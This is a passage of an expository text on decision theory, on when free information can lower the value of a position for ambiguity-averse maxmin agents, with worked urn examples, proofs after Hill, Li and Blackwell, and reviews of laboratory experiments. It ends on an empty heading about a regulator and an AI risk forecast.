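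This doesn't yet cover an investor who can choose whether to hear the news, since she knows what will follow from each choice. Hill responds that her choice changes her prior set. He compares her to someone deciding whether to insure a house, who should judge buying insurance by the probability of damage if the house is insured, and going without by the probability if it isn't. In the same way, the investor should judge accepting or refusing the news by the prior set she would hold after making that choice.

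Let C be the set she would hold just after refusing the information, and D the set she would hold after accepting it but just before the news arrives. By Hill's Proposition 3, the information has non-negative value for a dynamically consistent maxmin agent in every decision problem if and only if D is a subset of C.

If D lies inside C, each act's lowest expected utility is at least as high after accepting the information as after refusing it. Dynamic consistency then ensures that choosing after the news is at least as good as choosing any one act in advance. If D contains a prior outside C, some bet has a lower worst case under D than under C, so an agent with only that bet available is worse off accepting.

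### The investor's two cases

Hill's investor initially expects to learn whether the result is regular. Someone then offers to tell her whether it is bad. If she refuses, her set gives "regular" a probability of exactly 1/3 and "bad" any probability from 0 to 2/3.

In case i, she expects the offered news in addition to the news she already expected, so she will learn the exact result. Her set after accepting still gives "regular" a probability of 1/3, and it gives "bad" a probability between 2/9 and 4/9. This set lies inside the first one, so accepting can never be worse for her.

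In case ii, she expects the offered news to replace the other news. After accepting, she gives "bad" a probability between 1/5 and 3/5. If the result is not bad, she gives "regular" a probability between 1/3 and 1. Together, these ranges put the overall probability of "regular" between 2/15 and 4/5, so the new set is not inside the old one.

Hill points out that the information then has a negative value when she must choose between a bet on "regular" and a bet on "good". With a prize of 10, the values for this choice and for the choice between u and d are:

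| Choice | Refuse and choose at once | Accept, case i | Accept, case ii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on "regular" or on "good" | 3.33 | 5.56 | 1.33 |
| u or d | 6.67 | 10 | 4.67 |

In case i, the information is worth 2.22 for the first choice and 3.33 for the second. In case ii, it is worth −2 for both.

### Does refused information always have an opportunity cost?

Hill concludes that a dynamically consistent agent refuses information only when accepting it would compromise other information the agent expected to receive. Such a refusal is reasonable because the information was not really free.

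Case ii does not support this. In Hill's model, an agent that refuses chooses immediately, before the news about "regular" would arrive, so the investor cannot use that news. Even if she could wait for it, it would not help her with the first choice. If she learned that the result was regular, she would win 10 by betting on it, and if not, neither bet would be worth anything in the worst case. Her position would be worth 3.33, the same as if she chose at once. Yet accepting the offer lowers that value by 2.

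The loss comes from the change in her prior set. She had solid evidence that "regular" has a probability of 1/3, and agreeing to hear whether the result is bad does not remove that evidence. But a dynamically consistent agent that expects only the news "bad" or "not bad" must have a rectangular prior set, and hers becomes rectangular by dropping the 1/3. The comparison with insurance also fails, because an insured owner may take less care of the house and so change the chance of damage, whereas the investor's decision to listen has no effect on the drug.

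In the two-urn problem, the loss can arise even when the agent gives up no other information by accepting the urn's name. Suppose it will hear nothing if it refuses. By Hill's proposition, learning the name is harmless in every decision problem only if the set of priors the agent uses after accepting lies inside its original set. The set it uses after accepting must also be rectangular. But under every prior in the original set, the shares of black marbles in X and Y add up to 1. If a rectangular set contained two such priors, it would also contain a prior spliced from them under which the shares don't add up to 1. So the only rectangular sets inside the original are those with a single prior.

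The agent would have to become certain of how the marbles are divided just by agreeing to hear which urn the coin picked. If it moves to the rectangular hull instead, it will still pay any price below 1 to refuse the information.

Hill can still say that accepting makes this agent less informed, because he counts one position as at least as informative as another only if an agent in it does at least as well whatever its utility function and options. An agent whose prior set widens can therefore count as less informed even when it has missed no news. The opportunity cost is then another name for the wider set, so it gives no separate reason to think the refusal sensible.

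Hill shows that the maxmin rule and dynamic consistency do not by themselves force an agent to refuse information, because the agent could accept it and settle on a single prior. But an agent adopts a set of priors because it has no good reason to settle on one, and being offered information about something else does not give it such a reason.

The table compares the three remedies, using the two-urn problem with no limit on the split for the last column.

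| Remedy | What the agent keeps | What it gives up | Paying to avoid the urn's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating to fit the plan | The maxmin rule, its original prior set before any news, and its best plan | Consequentialism, and having the same beliefs whenever it has the same evidence | Never |
| Non-dominated-set rule | Prior-by-prior updating, consequentialism and independence | A complete ranking of options, and an explanation of the Ellsberg choices | Permitted up to 1.5, never required |
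| Redrawn tree | The maxmin rule, consequentialism, and dynamic consistency for the news it expects | A prior set that stays the same whether it accepts or refuses news | Any price below 1 if it adopts the hull on accepting; never if it settles on one prior |

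## Which information can have negative value

A maxmin agent that keeps its original prior set has reason to avoid some signals and seek out others. In the two-urn problem, it would pay any price below 1 to avoid hearing the urn's name, but almost 0.5 to see the marble before betting. Information that reveals what every option pays, as seeing the marble does, never has negative value.

### Complete information

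Suppose a signal reveals the true state, so the agent can pick the act that pays most in that state. Let a\* be the best act without the signal.

1. In every state s, the best act pays at least as much as a\*: max over a of u(a(s)) ≥ u(a\*(s)).
2. Averaging over the states preserves this inequality. Under every prior P in the set, Σ P(s) max over a of u(a(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) u(a\*(s)).
3. The lowest value of the left side is therefore at least the lowest value of the right side, which is V(a\*).

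The agent can follow this plan without committing to it in advance. Once it knows the state, every updated prior gives that state a probability of 1, so no ambiguity remains that could lead it to change the plan.

In the two-urn problem, an agent that sees the marble before choosing bets on black if the marble is black and declines if it is white. Every prior gives black a probability of 1/2, so the expected payoff is 1.5 under every prior. The proof still applies even though the colour does not reveal the urn, because it requires only that the signal determine each option's payoff, and no payoff depends on the urn.

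| What the agent learns | What it does | Value | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Bets | 1 | 0 |
| The urn's name | Declines | 0 | −1 |
| The marble's colour | Bets if black, declines if white | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Both | Bets if black, declines if white | 1.5 | +0.5 |

More information is not always better for a worst-case decision-maker, but complete information is at least as good as any other signal. It lets the decision-maker choose the best act for each state, and no act chosen after a partial signal can do better in that state.

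Li (2015), in *Preferences for Partial Information and Ambiguity*, proves that even a partial signal is harmless if it reveals a\*'s payoff. The agent can still choose a\* and get that known payoff, so it will switch only to an act whose worst case is at least as good. It therefore does at least as well under every prior.

So a signal cannot hurt an agent whose best uninformed choice has a sure payoff, because that payoff is the same whatever the signal. Extra caution can therefore make an agent more willing to learn. With no limit on the split of the marbles, learning the urn's name is worth 0 to an agent certain that each urn holds five black marbles and −1 to an agent with the original prior set. It is also worth 0 to the most cautious agent, which uses the rectangular hull and declines the bet even without knowing the name.

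### Event complementarity

Li considers an agent who cannot act on partial information, in order to isolate the harm that the information does. His example is Bob, an economics student who has sent off his job applications and now avoids online rumours about which universities are interviewing. Bob may have a fair idea of his overall chance of a good job and of the chance that demand for his kind of research is weak, but little idea of his chance of a good job if demand is weak. Hearing about demand would force him to estimate this last chance, which is harder to judge.

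Li calls an agent averse to partial information if it never prefers to receive news about an act that it already holds and cannot change. Li's agent is dynamically consistent and consequentialist, yet it can still make the Ellsberg choices because it gives up an assumption that economists call reduction, under which an act's value depends only on its outcome in each state. The agent also cares about the information it will receive along the way, and in the maxmin case it evaluates acts recursively.

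Li proves that such an agent is averse to partial information exactly when its preferences without any news satisfy a property he calls event complementarity. The property applies to any event E, act f and sure payoff x for which the agent would be indifferent between f and x once it knew E had occurred. It requires that, before any news arrives, the agent likes f at least as much as an act that pays x on E and the same as f elsewhere.

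In Ellsberg's urn, let E be the event that the ball drawn is not yellow. Act d pays 10 if the ball is red or yellow, and act u pays 10 if it is black or yellow.

| Act | Value after "not yellow" | Levelled version | Lowest value of the act | Lowest value of the levelled version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0 | 0 on black or red, 10 on yellow | 6.67 | 0 |
| u | 3.33 | 3.33 on black or red, 10 on yellow | 3.33 | 3.33 |

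Both acts satisfy the property, and levelling d greatly reduces its value. Levelling removes the payoff on red, which hedged the payoff on yellow, and leaves a bet on yellow alone, which is worth 0.

The proof levels an act one group of states at a time:

1. Take an act f and a signal that will reveal one of several groups of states. In each group, replace f's payoffs with the sure amount that the agent would find equally good once it knew that group.
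2. If no news is coming, event complementarity implies that none of these replacements raises the act's value.
3. If the agent expects the signal, the replacements make no difference, since it will find the old and new payoffs equally good when it hears the news.
4. The fully levelled act pays a single amount in each group. The signal settles that payoff completely, so the levelled act has the same value with and without it.
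5. Hence f with the signal is worth the same as the levelled act, which is worth no more than f without the signal.

Conversely, suppose levelling some act on an event E would raise the act's value. The agent would then welcome a signal that reveals only that E occurred or, if E did not occur, the exact state. The agent would therefore not be averse to partial information.

Every maxmin agent satisfies event complementarity. So does an agent with Choquet expected utility, whose weights on events need not add up as probabilities do, if the agent is ambiguity-averse in the sense of liking hedges. But event complementarity is not the same as ambiguity aversion. An agent with multiplier preferences considers every distribution but adds to each one's expected utility a penalty that grows with its distance from a reference distribution. Li finds that this agent can be averse to ambiguity and still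 indifferent to partial news about a fixed act. With other penalties, the agent may welcome such news.

A similar thing happens if an ambiguity-averse agent averages over its priors instead of using the worst one. In one of Li's examples, such an agent prefers not to be told whether the ball is yellow when it holds a bet on black or on "red or yellow", both of which have known odds. It prefers to be told when it holds a bet on red or on "black or yellow".

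Li suggests that people's avoidance of partial information could also be evidence of ambiguity aversion. The inference is weak because other motives produce the same behaviour. His own examples include people who decline to learn the results of genetic tests for cancer risk, and he notes that they mention their emotional reaction as a reason.

Li also divides the value of information into two parts. One is the gain from being able to match the act to the signal, which is never negative. The other is the change in the value of the best single act when the agent expects news, which is never positive for a maxmin agent. Seeing the marble's colour brings a gain of 0.5 and no loss, while hearing the urn's name brings no gain and a loss of 1.

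### Blackwell's order

Many signals are noisy, and statisticians describe a noisy signal as an experiment, which gives the probability of each result in each state. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell defined one experiment as more informative than another if adding noise to the first reproduces the second. For example, if a test is right 90 per cent of the time, randomly reversing a quarter of its results produces a test that is right 70 per cent of the time. Blackwell proved that one experiment is more informative than another exactly when every expected-utility maximiser, whatever its prior and its options, finds it at least as valuable as the other.

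In 2012 the economist Boğaçhan Çelen extended this theorem to maxmin agents. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, states the value that Çelen gives an experiment as

max over plans σ of min over P in C of the expected utility of following σ under P,

where a plan fixes a response, possibly a random one, to each result. The agent chooses the whole plan before it sees any result, and it judges the plan by its original prior set.

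Blackwell's order still holds because the agent can imitate the noisier experiment. If it has a good plan for a test that is right 70 per cent of the time but receives a 90 per cent test instead, it can reverse a quarter of the results at random and follow the old plan. In each state, it then takes each act with the same probability as before, so its expected utility is the same under every prior, and so is its worst case. The best plan for the 90 per cent test must be at least as good. The converse also holds. An expected-utility maximiser is a maxmin agent with one prior, so if every maxmin agent finds one experiment at least as valuable as another, Blackwell's original theorem implies that it is more informative.

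Imitation works only if the agent still follows the plan after seeing the result. Bricet (2018, *The price for instrumentally valuable information*) notes that an extension of the theorem to a wider class of ambiguity-averse agents also requires full commitment. Heyen and Wiesenfarth (2015, *Informativeness of experiments for MEU*) object that Çelen's definition of value contradicts recursive utility, which makes his agent dynamically inconsistent. They offer a recursive definition instead.

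Without commitment, the order can fail even for an error-free experiment. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* describes an agent deciding whether to approve a policy for one population after a study of another. The policy's effect in the study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the target population differs from this by at most 1. The agent is also sure that the effect in the target population is 0 on average. For example, if the average effect in the target population is −1 when the study effect is −2, it must be 1 when the study effect is 2.

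The study can do harm if approval yields the effect in the target population and rejection yields −2. (In the original example, rejection yields a certain 0, which ties for best without the study, so the study cannot do harm.) Without the study, approval is worth 0 and the agent approves. Suppose the study is perfectly accurate and reveals the effect in the study population. If that effect is −2, approval could yield −3 on average, so the agent rejects and gets −2. If it is 2, the agent approves, and approval is worth 1 in the worst case. The average of −2 and 1 is −0.5, compared with 0 without the study, so the study is worth −0.5.

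As with the urns, learning the result removes a hedge, because a good average effect after one result would offset a bad one after the other. If the agent could fix its response beforehand, it would approve regardless of the result, and the study would be worth 0.

### A prior set that preserves the order

Now suppose the agent has no view about the average effect in the target population. Approval without the study is worth −1, the average of −3 and 1. With the study, the agent makes the same choices as before and its position is worth −0.5, so the study is worth +0.5.

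| What the agent assumes | Without the study | With the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect in the target population averages 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Nothing about the average | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* gives a general condition that the second prior set meets. Sort the states into groups, so that the probability of each result depends only on the group and not on which state within it is true. In the example, one group contains the target effects that could accompany a study effect of −2, and the other contains those that could accompany 2. The prior set must meet two requirements:

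- All the priors give each group the same probability.
- Within each group, the agent may allow any closed and convex range of conditional distributions, but it must be able to combine any choice from one group's range with any choice from another's.

Assuming that the effect averages 0 breaks the second requirement, because it links the two groups. Two urns that hold ten black marbles between them break the requirement for the same reason, while two urns filled independently satisfy it. In Ellsberg's urn, the set fits a division into "black" and "not black", but the signal "yellow" splits the "not black" group.

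*Partially Identified Ambiguity* proves that more informative experiments are never worth less to agents with such a prior set, even without commitment:

1. For each act a and group g, let m(a, g) be the lowest expected utility of a within g.
2. A result changes the probabilities of the groups but tells the agent nothing about which state within a group is true. After any result, the range of distributions within each group is therefore the same as before.
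3. The worst distributions in all the groups can occur together, so the lowest expected utility of a after a result is the average of m(a, g) over the groups, weighted by their updated probabilities.
4. The agent therefore chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would if the groups were the states and m(a, g) were the payoffs. Blackwell's original theorem then applies.

Receiving no data is the least informative experiment, so free data from any experiment of this kind has a value of at least 0. The proof assumes that payoffs depend on the unknown state and not on the data.

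The paper connects the condition to a test of whether the agent's beliefs are consistent. If all the priors agree on the probability of each result, one can average the updated prior sets over the results. This average always returns the original prior when there is only one, but the paper proves that it returns the original set of priors exactly when the two requirements hold. Otherwise, an agent that chooses by the worst case after each result acts on priors it had ruled out. The paper concludes that statisticians should do this only when their prior set meets the requirements.

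This would rule out some common methods. For example, a statistician might include every distribution within a fixed statistical distance of one benchmark, but the probabilities of the groups then usually vary from prior to prior, which breaks the first requirement. Fixing those probabilities and defining a separate neighbourhood within each group satisfies both requirements. But a statistician who knows that the effect averages 0 would have to discard that knowledge to meet them, just as the agent in the two-urn problem does when it adopts the rectangular hull.

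### When the accuracy itself is uncertain

The study did harm even though its accuracy was known. But if the payoffs depend only on a single yes-or-no fact, a test of that fact with known accuracy cannot hurt a maxmin agent, however wide the agent's range of probabilities for the fact.

Suppose an agent would invest in a project if it received no further information. Investing pays more if the project is good, so the agent's worst case is the lowest probability of "good". That prior is still the worst one after every test result, and it also makes encouraging results least likely. Because the same prior gives the worst case throughout, the worst-case value of investing, averaged over the possible results, is the same as without the test. The agent can therefore only gain from choosing after it sees the result. Li reaches the same conclusion for an investor choosing whether to buy or sell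 short a risky asset, when the probability of a high value is ambiguous but the accuracy of the signal is known.

The agent loses this protection when the information's accuracy is ambiguous, even if the agent has a precise probability for the fact itself. Suppose the project is good with a probability of exactly 1/2. Investing pays 6 if it is good and −4 if it is bad, and declining pays 0. Without a report, investing is worth 1. Now suppose the agent can get a free report that rates the project good or bad, and the rating is correct with probability q whether the project is good or bad. Investing is worth 10q − 4 after a "good" report and 6 − 10q after a "bad" one.

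If the agent knows only that q is between 0.5 and 0.9, the report is never worse than a coin toss and may be very accurate. But after "bad", the worst case for investing is that the report is very accurate, so the agent declines. After "good", the worst case is that the report is uninformative, so the agent invests, which it values at 1. Its position is therefore worth 0.5 with the report and 1 without it, so the report's value is −0.5.

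| Range of q | Choice after "good" | Choice after "bad" | Value with the report | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 exactly | Invest | Decline | 2 | +1 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | Invest | Decline | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Invest | Decline | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | Invest | Decline | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.55 | Invest | Invest | 1 | 0 |

These values use consistent planning. Recursive evaluation agrees except in the last row, where it gives −0.25.

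The report has negative value when the range of q includes values above and below 0.6, the accuracy at which investing after a bad report would just break even. The agent declines after a bad report because the report may be accurate enough to justify declining, but beforehand the agent fears that it will not be. An agent sure that q was above 0.6 would be right to follow a bad report, and one sure that q was below 0.6 would ignore it and lose nothing. The urn's name is an extreme case because, as evidence that the marble is black, "urn X" could be anything from conclusive to completely misleading.

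The information would no longer have negative value if the agent also learned the report's accuracy, q. An agent that knows q invests after either result if q is below 0.6, and follows the report if q is higher. Its position is then worth at least 1 whatever q is, so the report and its accuracy together have a worst-case value of 0, compared with −0.5 for the report alone.

In general, a maxmin agent cannot lose by learning only which of its priors is correct. The best act under the correct prior is worth at least as much as a\* is under that prior, and therefore at least V(a\*). *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) studies maxmin agents that learn in a similar way. They observe the whole distribution of an experiment's results instead of a single result, and narrow their set of beliefs instead of updating each member. The paper derives an order for these agents that preserves every ranking in Blackwell's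 order and can also rank experiments that Blackwell's order does not.

### A checklist

The test for whether a free signal can hurt a maxmin agent starts with a\*, the agent's best act without the signal. If the answer to any of the first five questions is yes, the signal is harmless.

1. Can the agent fix its response to every result beforehand?
2. Does the signal settle what a\* pays? It does if the signal is complete or if a\* has a sure payoff.
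3. Does the signal reveal only which prior is correct?
4. Do the payoffs depend on a single yes-or-no fact, and does the agent know how accurate the signal is about that fact?
5. Can you sort the states into groups with agreed probabilities and unlinked ranges of beliefs, so that the signal bears only on which group is true?
6. If every answer is "no", does recursive evaluation give a\* a lower value than V(a\*)? If it does not, the signal is harmless. If it does, predict what the agent will choose after each result and find the lowest expected utility of that plan under the original prior set. Under consistent planning, the signal hurts exactly when this figure is below V(a\*).

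## Laboratory tests: do people refuse free information under ambiguity?

Experimenters can offer people the same bet with and without a piece of news and see which they prefer. Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020) did this with 115 people in Heidelberg in *A Test of Information Aversion*. They believe it was the first such test to use news that was true and unambiguous.

### A bet with the colour hidden or shown

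An urn holds 21 balls. Five are green and numbered 1, five are blue and numbered 2, and the other eleven are either green 3s or blue 4s in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. The low bet pays €10 if the number is 1 or 2, the high bet pays €10 if it is 3 or 4, and a losing bet pays €4. The low bet wins on ten balls and the high bet wins on eleven, however many of the eleven are green.

Participants chose between these bets for two such urns. For one urn, they knew nothing about the ball. For the other, they knew the ball's colour, and every payoff was 50 cents higher. They then chose which of their two bets they preferred.

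Learning the colour removes a hedge, as learning the urn's name did in the two-urn problem. If the ball is green, the high bet wins only on a 3, and there may be no green 3s, so its chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 11/16, and the low bet's anything from 5/16 to 1. The same is true if the ball is blue.

A risk-neutral maxmin agent that doesn't know the colour takes the high bet, which is worth €7.14. The table shows how much it would lose by learning the colour, before adding the 50 cents.

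| Green 3s considered possible | Bet after learning the colour | Loss, recursive evaluation | Loss, consistent planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | High | €0.14 | 0 |
| 4 to 7 | High | €0.48 | 0 |
| 3 to 8 | Low | €0.84 | €0.29 |
| 0 to 11 | Low | €1.27 | €0.29 |

Kops and Pasichnichenko use recursive evaluation, under which 50 cents is just enough to compensate an agent that considers four to seven green 3s possible. More cautious agents should turn down the 50 cents.

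In the experiment, 71 of the 115 participants (62 per cent) gave up the 50 cents and preferred the bet with the colour hidden. Two further choices, similar to Ellsberg's, measured their attitudes to ambiguity.

| Attitude to ambiguity | Participants | Preferred the colour hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Averse | 39 | 30 (77%) |
| Neutral | 68 | 37 (54%) |
| Seeking | 8 | 4 (50%) |

Ambiguity-averse participants gave up the 50 cents more often than the others did (77 against 54 per cent), as the theory predicts, though the correlation is modest (0.22). But a maxmin agent cautious enough to give up 50 cents would also have made both ambiguity-averse choices, and 41 of the 71 people who gave it up did not. Participants who were not ambiguity-averse split almost evenly, about as they would have if they had chosen at random. The support for the theory therefore comes from the difference between the two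 groups, and much of the overall rate of 62 per cent needs another explanation.

The participants' bets also fit the theory poorly. In the table of predictions, every agent that would turn down the 50 cents also switches from the high bet to the low one when it learns the colour. Only 28 of the 71 made different bets on the two urns, and that share was not significantly larger than the share among the other participants.

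Participants also rated the strength of each preference on a five-point scale. When they knew the colour, those who gave up the money were less sure of their bet by an average of 1.14 points, compared with 0.41 for the others. People who dislike ambiguity would respond this way, but so would people who found the second bet harder to work out. The published article, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2023), *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion*, again finds that information can have negative value and that this correlates with ambiguity aversion. It also reports that neither an aversion to complexity nor information of ambiguous reliability can reproduce the results.

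### What the choice measures

In the 2020 experiment, the experimenters announced the colour before they handed out the decision sheets, so nobody refused to hear it. Participants chose between a ball whose colour they knew and another whose colour they didn't. To infer the value of information from these choices, Kops and Pasichnichenko assume that participants regarded the two urns as alike and would have chosen the same way after either colour. They checked the first assumption by asking participants to estimate the number of green balls in each urn. The gap between a person's two estimates did not differ significantly between those who gave up the money and those who did not.

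The choice shows directly that many people valued a bet less when they knew the ball's colour. Under recursive evaluation, an agent like this would also refuse to learn the colour in advance, because it scores learning by the values it will assign afterwards, but under consistent planning it would not refuse. If a consistent planner expects to switch to the low bet, that bet with the extra 50 cents is worth €7.36 before the draw, which is more than the €7.14 it can get without learning the colour. It would therefore ask to hear the colour, even if it later preferred the other urn.

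The stakes were also low. The experimenters paid each participant for one of five decisions, picked at random, so giving up 50 cents cost 10 cents on average. The main results held after Kops and Pasichnichenko dropped everyone who reported the weakest possible preference, so indifference probably does not explain them. But each person made the choice only once, so the experiment cannot show whether the preference is stable. The experimenters also did not explain to participants how the bets worked and then ask whether they wanted to change their minds, which is the test of rationality that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed.

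Paying participants for one randomly chosen decision may also distort the measure of ambiguity aversion. *Randomize at your own Risk* tested, with more than 400 people, whether participants treat their decisions separately or combine them. In the Heidelberg experiment, someone who combined the two Ellsberg-style choices could take the ambiguous bet both times and still have a known overall chance of winning, 8/21, the same as from taking the known odds both times. An ambiguity-averse person might then look ambiguity-seeking. Few people could have been misclassified this way, because only eight looked ambiguity-seeking.

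A more serious possibility is that participants were suspicious. In a typical Ellsberg experiment, someone else knows what is in the urn, and people may reasonably avoid betting against someone who knows more. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* finds that when experimenters remove this difference in knowledge but leave the ambiguity, participants prefer the ambiguous bet. That supports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's view that the Ellsberg choices come from a habit of wariness. The Heidelberg experimenters had checked the urns' contents before each session, so participants could have been wary of any bet whose odds depended on those contents, and learning the colour turned a bet with known odds into a bet of that kind.

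### Anxiety, regret and protected hopes

People avoid information for many reasons unrelated to ambiguity. A patient may put off a test to avoid waiting in fear after a bad result, or to keep a comforting belief. An investor may not want to know how a share they rejected performed, in case they regret the decision. Someone who feels each setback keenly may prefer to hear only the final outcome instead of following the ups and downs along the way.

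Most of these motives give participants little reason to avoid learning the ball's colour, because the colour is neither good nor bad news. Suppose a participant's best guess is that the eleven unknown balls divide evenly by colour. The high bet then has an 11/21 chance of winning before the announcement and the same chance after either colour (5.5 out of 10.5), so hearing the colour gives the participant no reason to lose hope or be disappointed. Regret does not favour hiding the colour either, since the ball's number eventually shows which bet would have won, whether or not the participant knew the colour beforehand.

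Outside the laboratory, researchers could separate the motives by varying the news and the odds:

- **Complete news.** Someone who is afraid of a diagnosis has most reason to avoid a conclusive test. A maxmin agent never has a reason to avoid one.
- **Known odds.** Fear of bad news can remain when every probability is known. The maxmin motive disappears, because the agent then has only one prior.
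- **News after the choice.** A person who fears regret wants to avoid learning what the rejected option would have paid. A maxmin agent that can no longer change its choice may still dislike partial news, as Li's theorem shows, but it has no objection to learning exactly how everything turned out.

Of the other possible motives, a dislike of repeated setbacks is the hardest to distinguish from ambiguity aversion, because both can lead someone to reject partial news but accept complete news. Researchers can tell them apart only in the case with known odds.

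Kops and Pasichnichenko suggest that ambiguity aversion could explain several known cases of people avoiding information. In one experiment, participants saw evidence that the effects of the 2007–2008 financial crisis would probably get worse, or evidence that they probably would not. They then preferred to read expert statements that agreed with the evidence they had seen. If ambiguity aversion is the cause, they avoided contrary statements because these would have made the outlook less clear. But people also like to find that they were right, which would explain the preference just as well. The same alternative explanation applies to the paper's other examples, political echo chambers and Americans who avoid evidence for evolution.

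### Do people abandon their plans?

In theory, a maxmin agent refuses free information because receiving it would lead the agent to abandon its plan. Experimenters can test for this change of plan without giving anyone the option to refuse information.

Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, used an urn with ten yellow balls and twenty that were blue or green in an unknown proportion. Participants made the two Ellsberg choices, then made them again supposing that the ball drawn was not green. To determine payment for the later choices, the experimenters drew until they got a ball that wasn't green. Dominiak and colleagues analysed the 84 of 90 participants who expressed a strict preference in every choice.

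Anyone with the Ellsberg preferences must violate dynamic consistency or consequentialism. Of the 46 ambiguity-averse participants, 35 violated only dynamic consistency, 6 violated only consequentialism, and 5 violated both. Of all 84 participants, 77 per cent satisfied consequentialism and 32 per cent satisfied dynamic consistency. The design explains part of this difference, because someone choosing at random would satisfy consequentialism half the time and dynamic consistency only a quarter of the time. But among participants who were not ambiguity-neutral, 79 per cent satisfied consequentialism and only 12 per cent satisfied dynamic consistency, so they kept to their plans less often than random choice would produce. The published version, Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012), also reports that the difference is larger among the ambiguity-averse.

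The same data are also evidence about how people update. One alternative to prior-by-prior updating keeps only the priors that made the news most likely. After "not green", this rule leaves only the prior with no green balls, so all twenty unknown balls are blue and a bet on blue looks best. Under prior-by-prior updating, an agent still fears that there are few blue balls and bets on yellow. Of the 35 participants who were ambiguity-averse and satisfied consequentialism, 29 bet on yellow.

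These participants only had to imagine the news, but in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) gave 157 people in Rotterdam a real signal. A bag held 200 cards, half with odd numbers and half with even. Each half had 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, with the same unknown split in both halves. To limit suspicion, another participant chose the split without knowing how it would affect anyone's winnings.

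Before the signal, participants named a colour to bet on if the drawn card was odd and a colour, possibly the same, to bet on if it was even. Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even wins on 67 cards, whatever the split, while betting on red for both wins on 66. Participants then learned whether the card was odd or even and chose a colour again. Once they know the card is odd, a bet on blue has an unknown chance of winning, while a bet on red still wins on 33 cards out of 100.

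In a separate pair of choices, 51 participants were ambiguity-averse. Of these, 47 per cent violated dynamic consistency and 26 per cent violated consequentialism. The gap was wider among the 22 of them who had hedged by choosing blue for one half and yellow for the other. After the signal, 17 switched to red and only 4 kept to their plan. Only 2 of the ambiguity-neutral participants who had hedged, about one in ten, switched to red.

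Another 18 ambiguity-averse participants satisfied both principles, but only by betting on red for both halves from the start, even though the hedge wins on one more card. An agent using a rectangular hull would do the same, because its worst case would combine few blue cards among the odd ones with few yellow cards among the even ones. But the participants didn't know they would learn anything before choosing again, so they had no reason to prepare for it. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest, more plausibly, that people didn't work out the hedge because it was worth only 5 cents more.

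Most of the people who had hedged changed their minds, but because the signal came as a surprise, the experiment cannot show whether they would have foreseen this or paid to prevent it.

### Messages that may be false

In *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019) asked Princeton undergraduates to value information before receiving it. The students could win $20 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with fifty balls of each of two colours. A computer then gave a colour, but whether it was the ball's actual colour depended on a chip drawn from a bag with an unknown mix of two colours.

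Suppose an agent thinks the chance of a truthful message is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Before the message, either colour wins with probability 1/2. After the message, whichever colour it names, the probability could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. This is dilation, as with Molinari's painted coin. For a risk-neutral maxmin agent, the value of a bet that pays $20 falls from $10 to $4.

Shishkin and Ortoleva measured the sure amount of money that people valued as much as the bet, both before and after a message. In a separate question, people chose in advance between no message and a message with the prize raised or lowered by up to $5. Under recursive evaluation, the agent in the example would refuse the message even with the full $5 added to the prize, because a 0.2 chance of $25 is worth only $5.

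The results for the 89 people whose answers they analysed were:

| | Averse (35) | Neutral (37) | Seeking (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valued the bet less after the message | 31% | 3% | 12% |
| Did not change their valuation | 57% | 68% | 29% |
| Valued the bet more | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| Would give up some prize money to avoid a message | 37% | 43% | 18% |

Most ambiguity-averse people did not lower their valuation. Although 31 per cent did, that figure may overstate the effect, because anyone who accidentally overvalued the bet at the start would look both more averse to ambiguity and more discouraged by the message. Ambiguity-averse people were no more willing than neutral people to pay to avoid a message. The published version, Shishkin and Ortoleva (2023), also reports that the value of the bet does not change for ambiguity-averse people and rises substantially for ambiguity-seeking ones.

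Shishkin and Ortoleva offer two explanations. People may follow an updating rule like Hanany and Klibanoff's, which preserves their original plan, or they may ignore messages that would make them worse off. People do not ignore every message, because when the urn itself had unknown contents, 34 per cent of ambiguity-averse people valued the bet more after a message and 17 per cent valued it less.

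Ambiguity may not be the only reason people react to unreliable messages. Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022), in *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, found that ambiguous language had a significant effect on participants proficient at Bayesian updating. According to Shishkin and Ortoleva's summary of an earlier version, people reacted similarly when a message's reliability was unknown and when it depended on a two-stage lottery with known odds. The message's complexity could explain such a reaction.

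### Which theory fits

The experiments in Mannheim and Rotterdam favour theories that retain consequentialism but not dynamic consistency. Most of the ambiguity-averse people who chose a hedge abandoned it after the news, as a maxmin agent who updates prior by prior would. The Princeton results do not fit that model, because the doubtful messages should have lowered the agent's valuation too.

The difference may arise because a doubtful message is easier to ignore than a plain fact. If a computer may be lying, a person can treat its message as noise and keep the original odds of one half. Someone who learns that a card is odd can't as easily act as if it might be even. This explanation would also fit Kops and Pasichnichenko's finding that information of ambiguous reliability does not reproduce their result. If it is right, people avoid the harm from unreliable news by ignoring it, as Bradley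 and Steele thought a sensible person would, but plain facts can still make them abandon a hedge.

None of these experiments distinguishes recursive evaluation from consistent planning, or either from a failure to foresee the switch. The Heidelberg urn could, if the experimenters offered the choice before announcing the colour. For example, a maxmin agent might think there are between three and eight green 3s. If it does not foresee its switch to the low bet, it will agree to learn the colour for a 10-cent bonus. If it follows consistent planning, it will refuse 10 cents but accept 50. If it uses recursive evaluation, it will refuse both.

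## A worst-case regulator offered an AI risk forecast: a model with numbers

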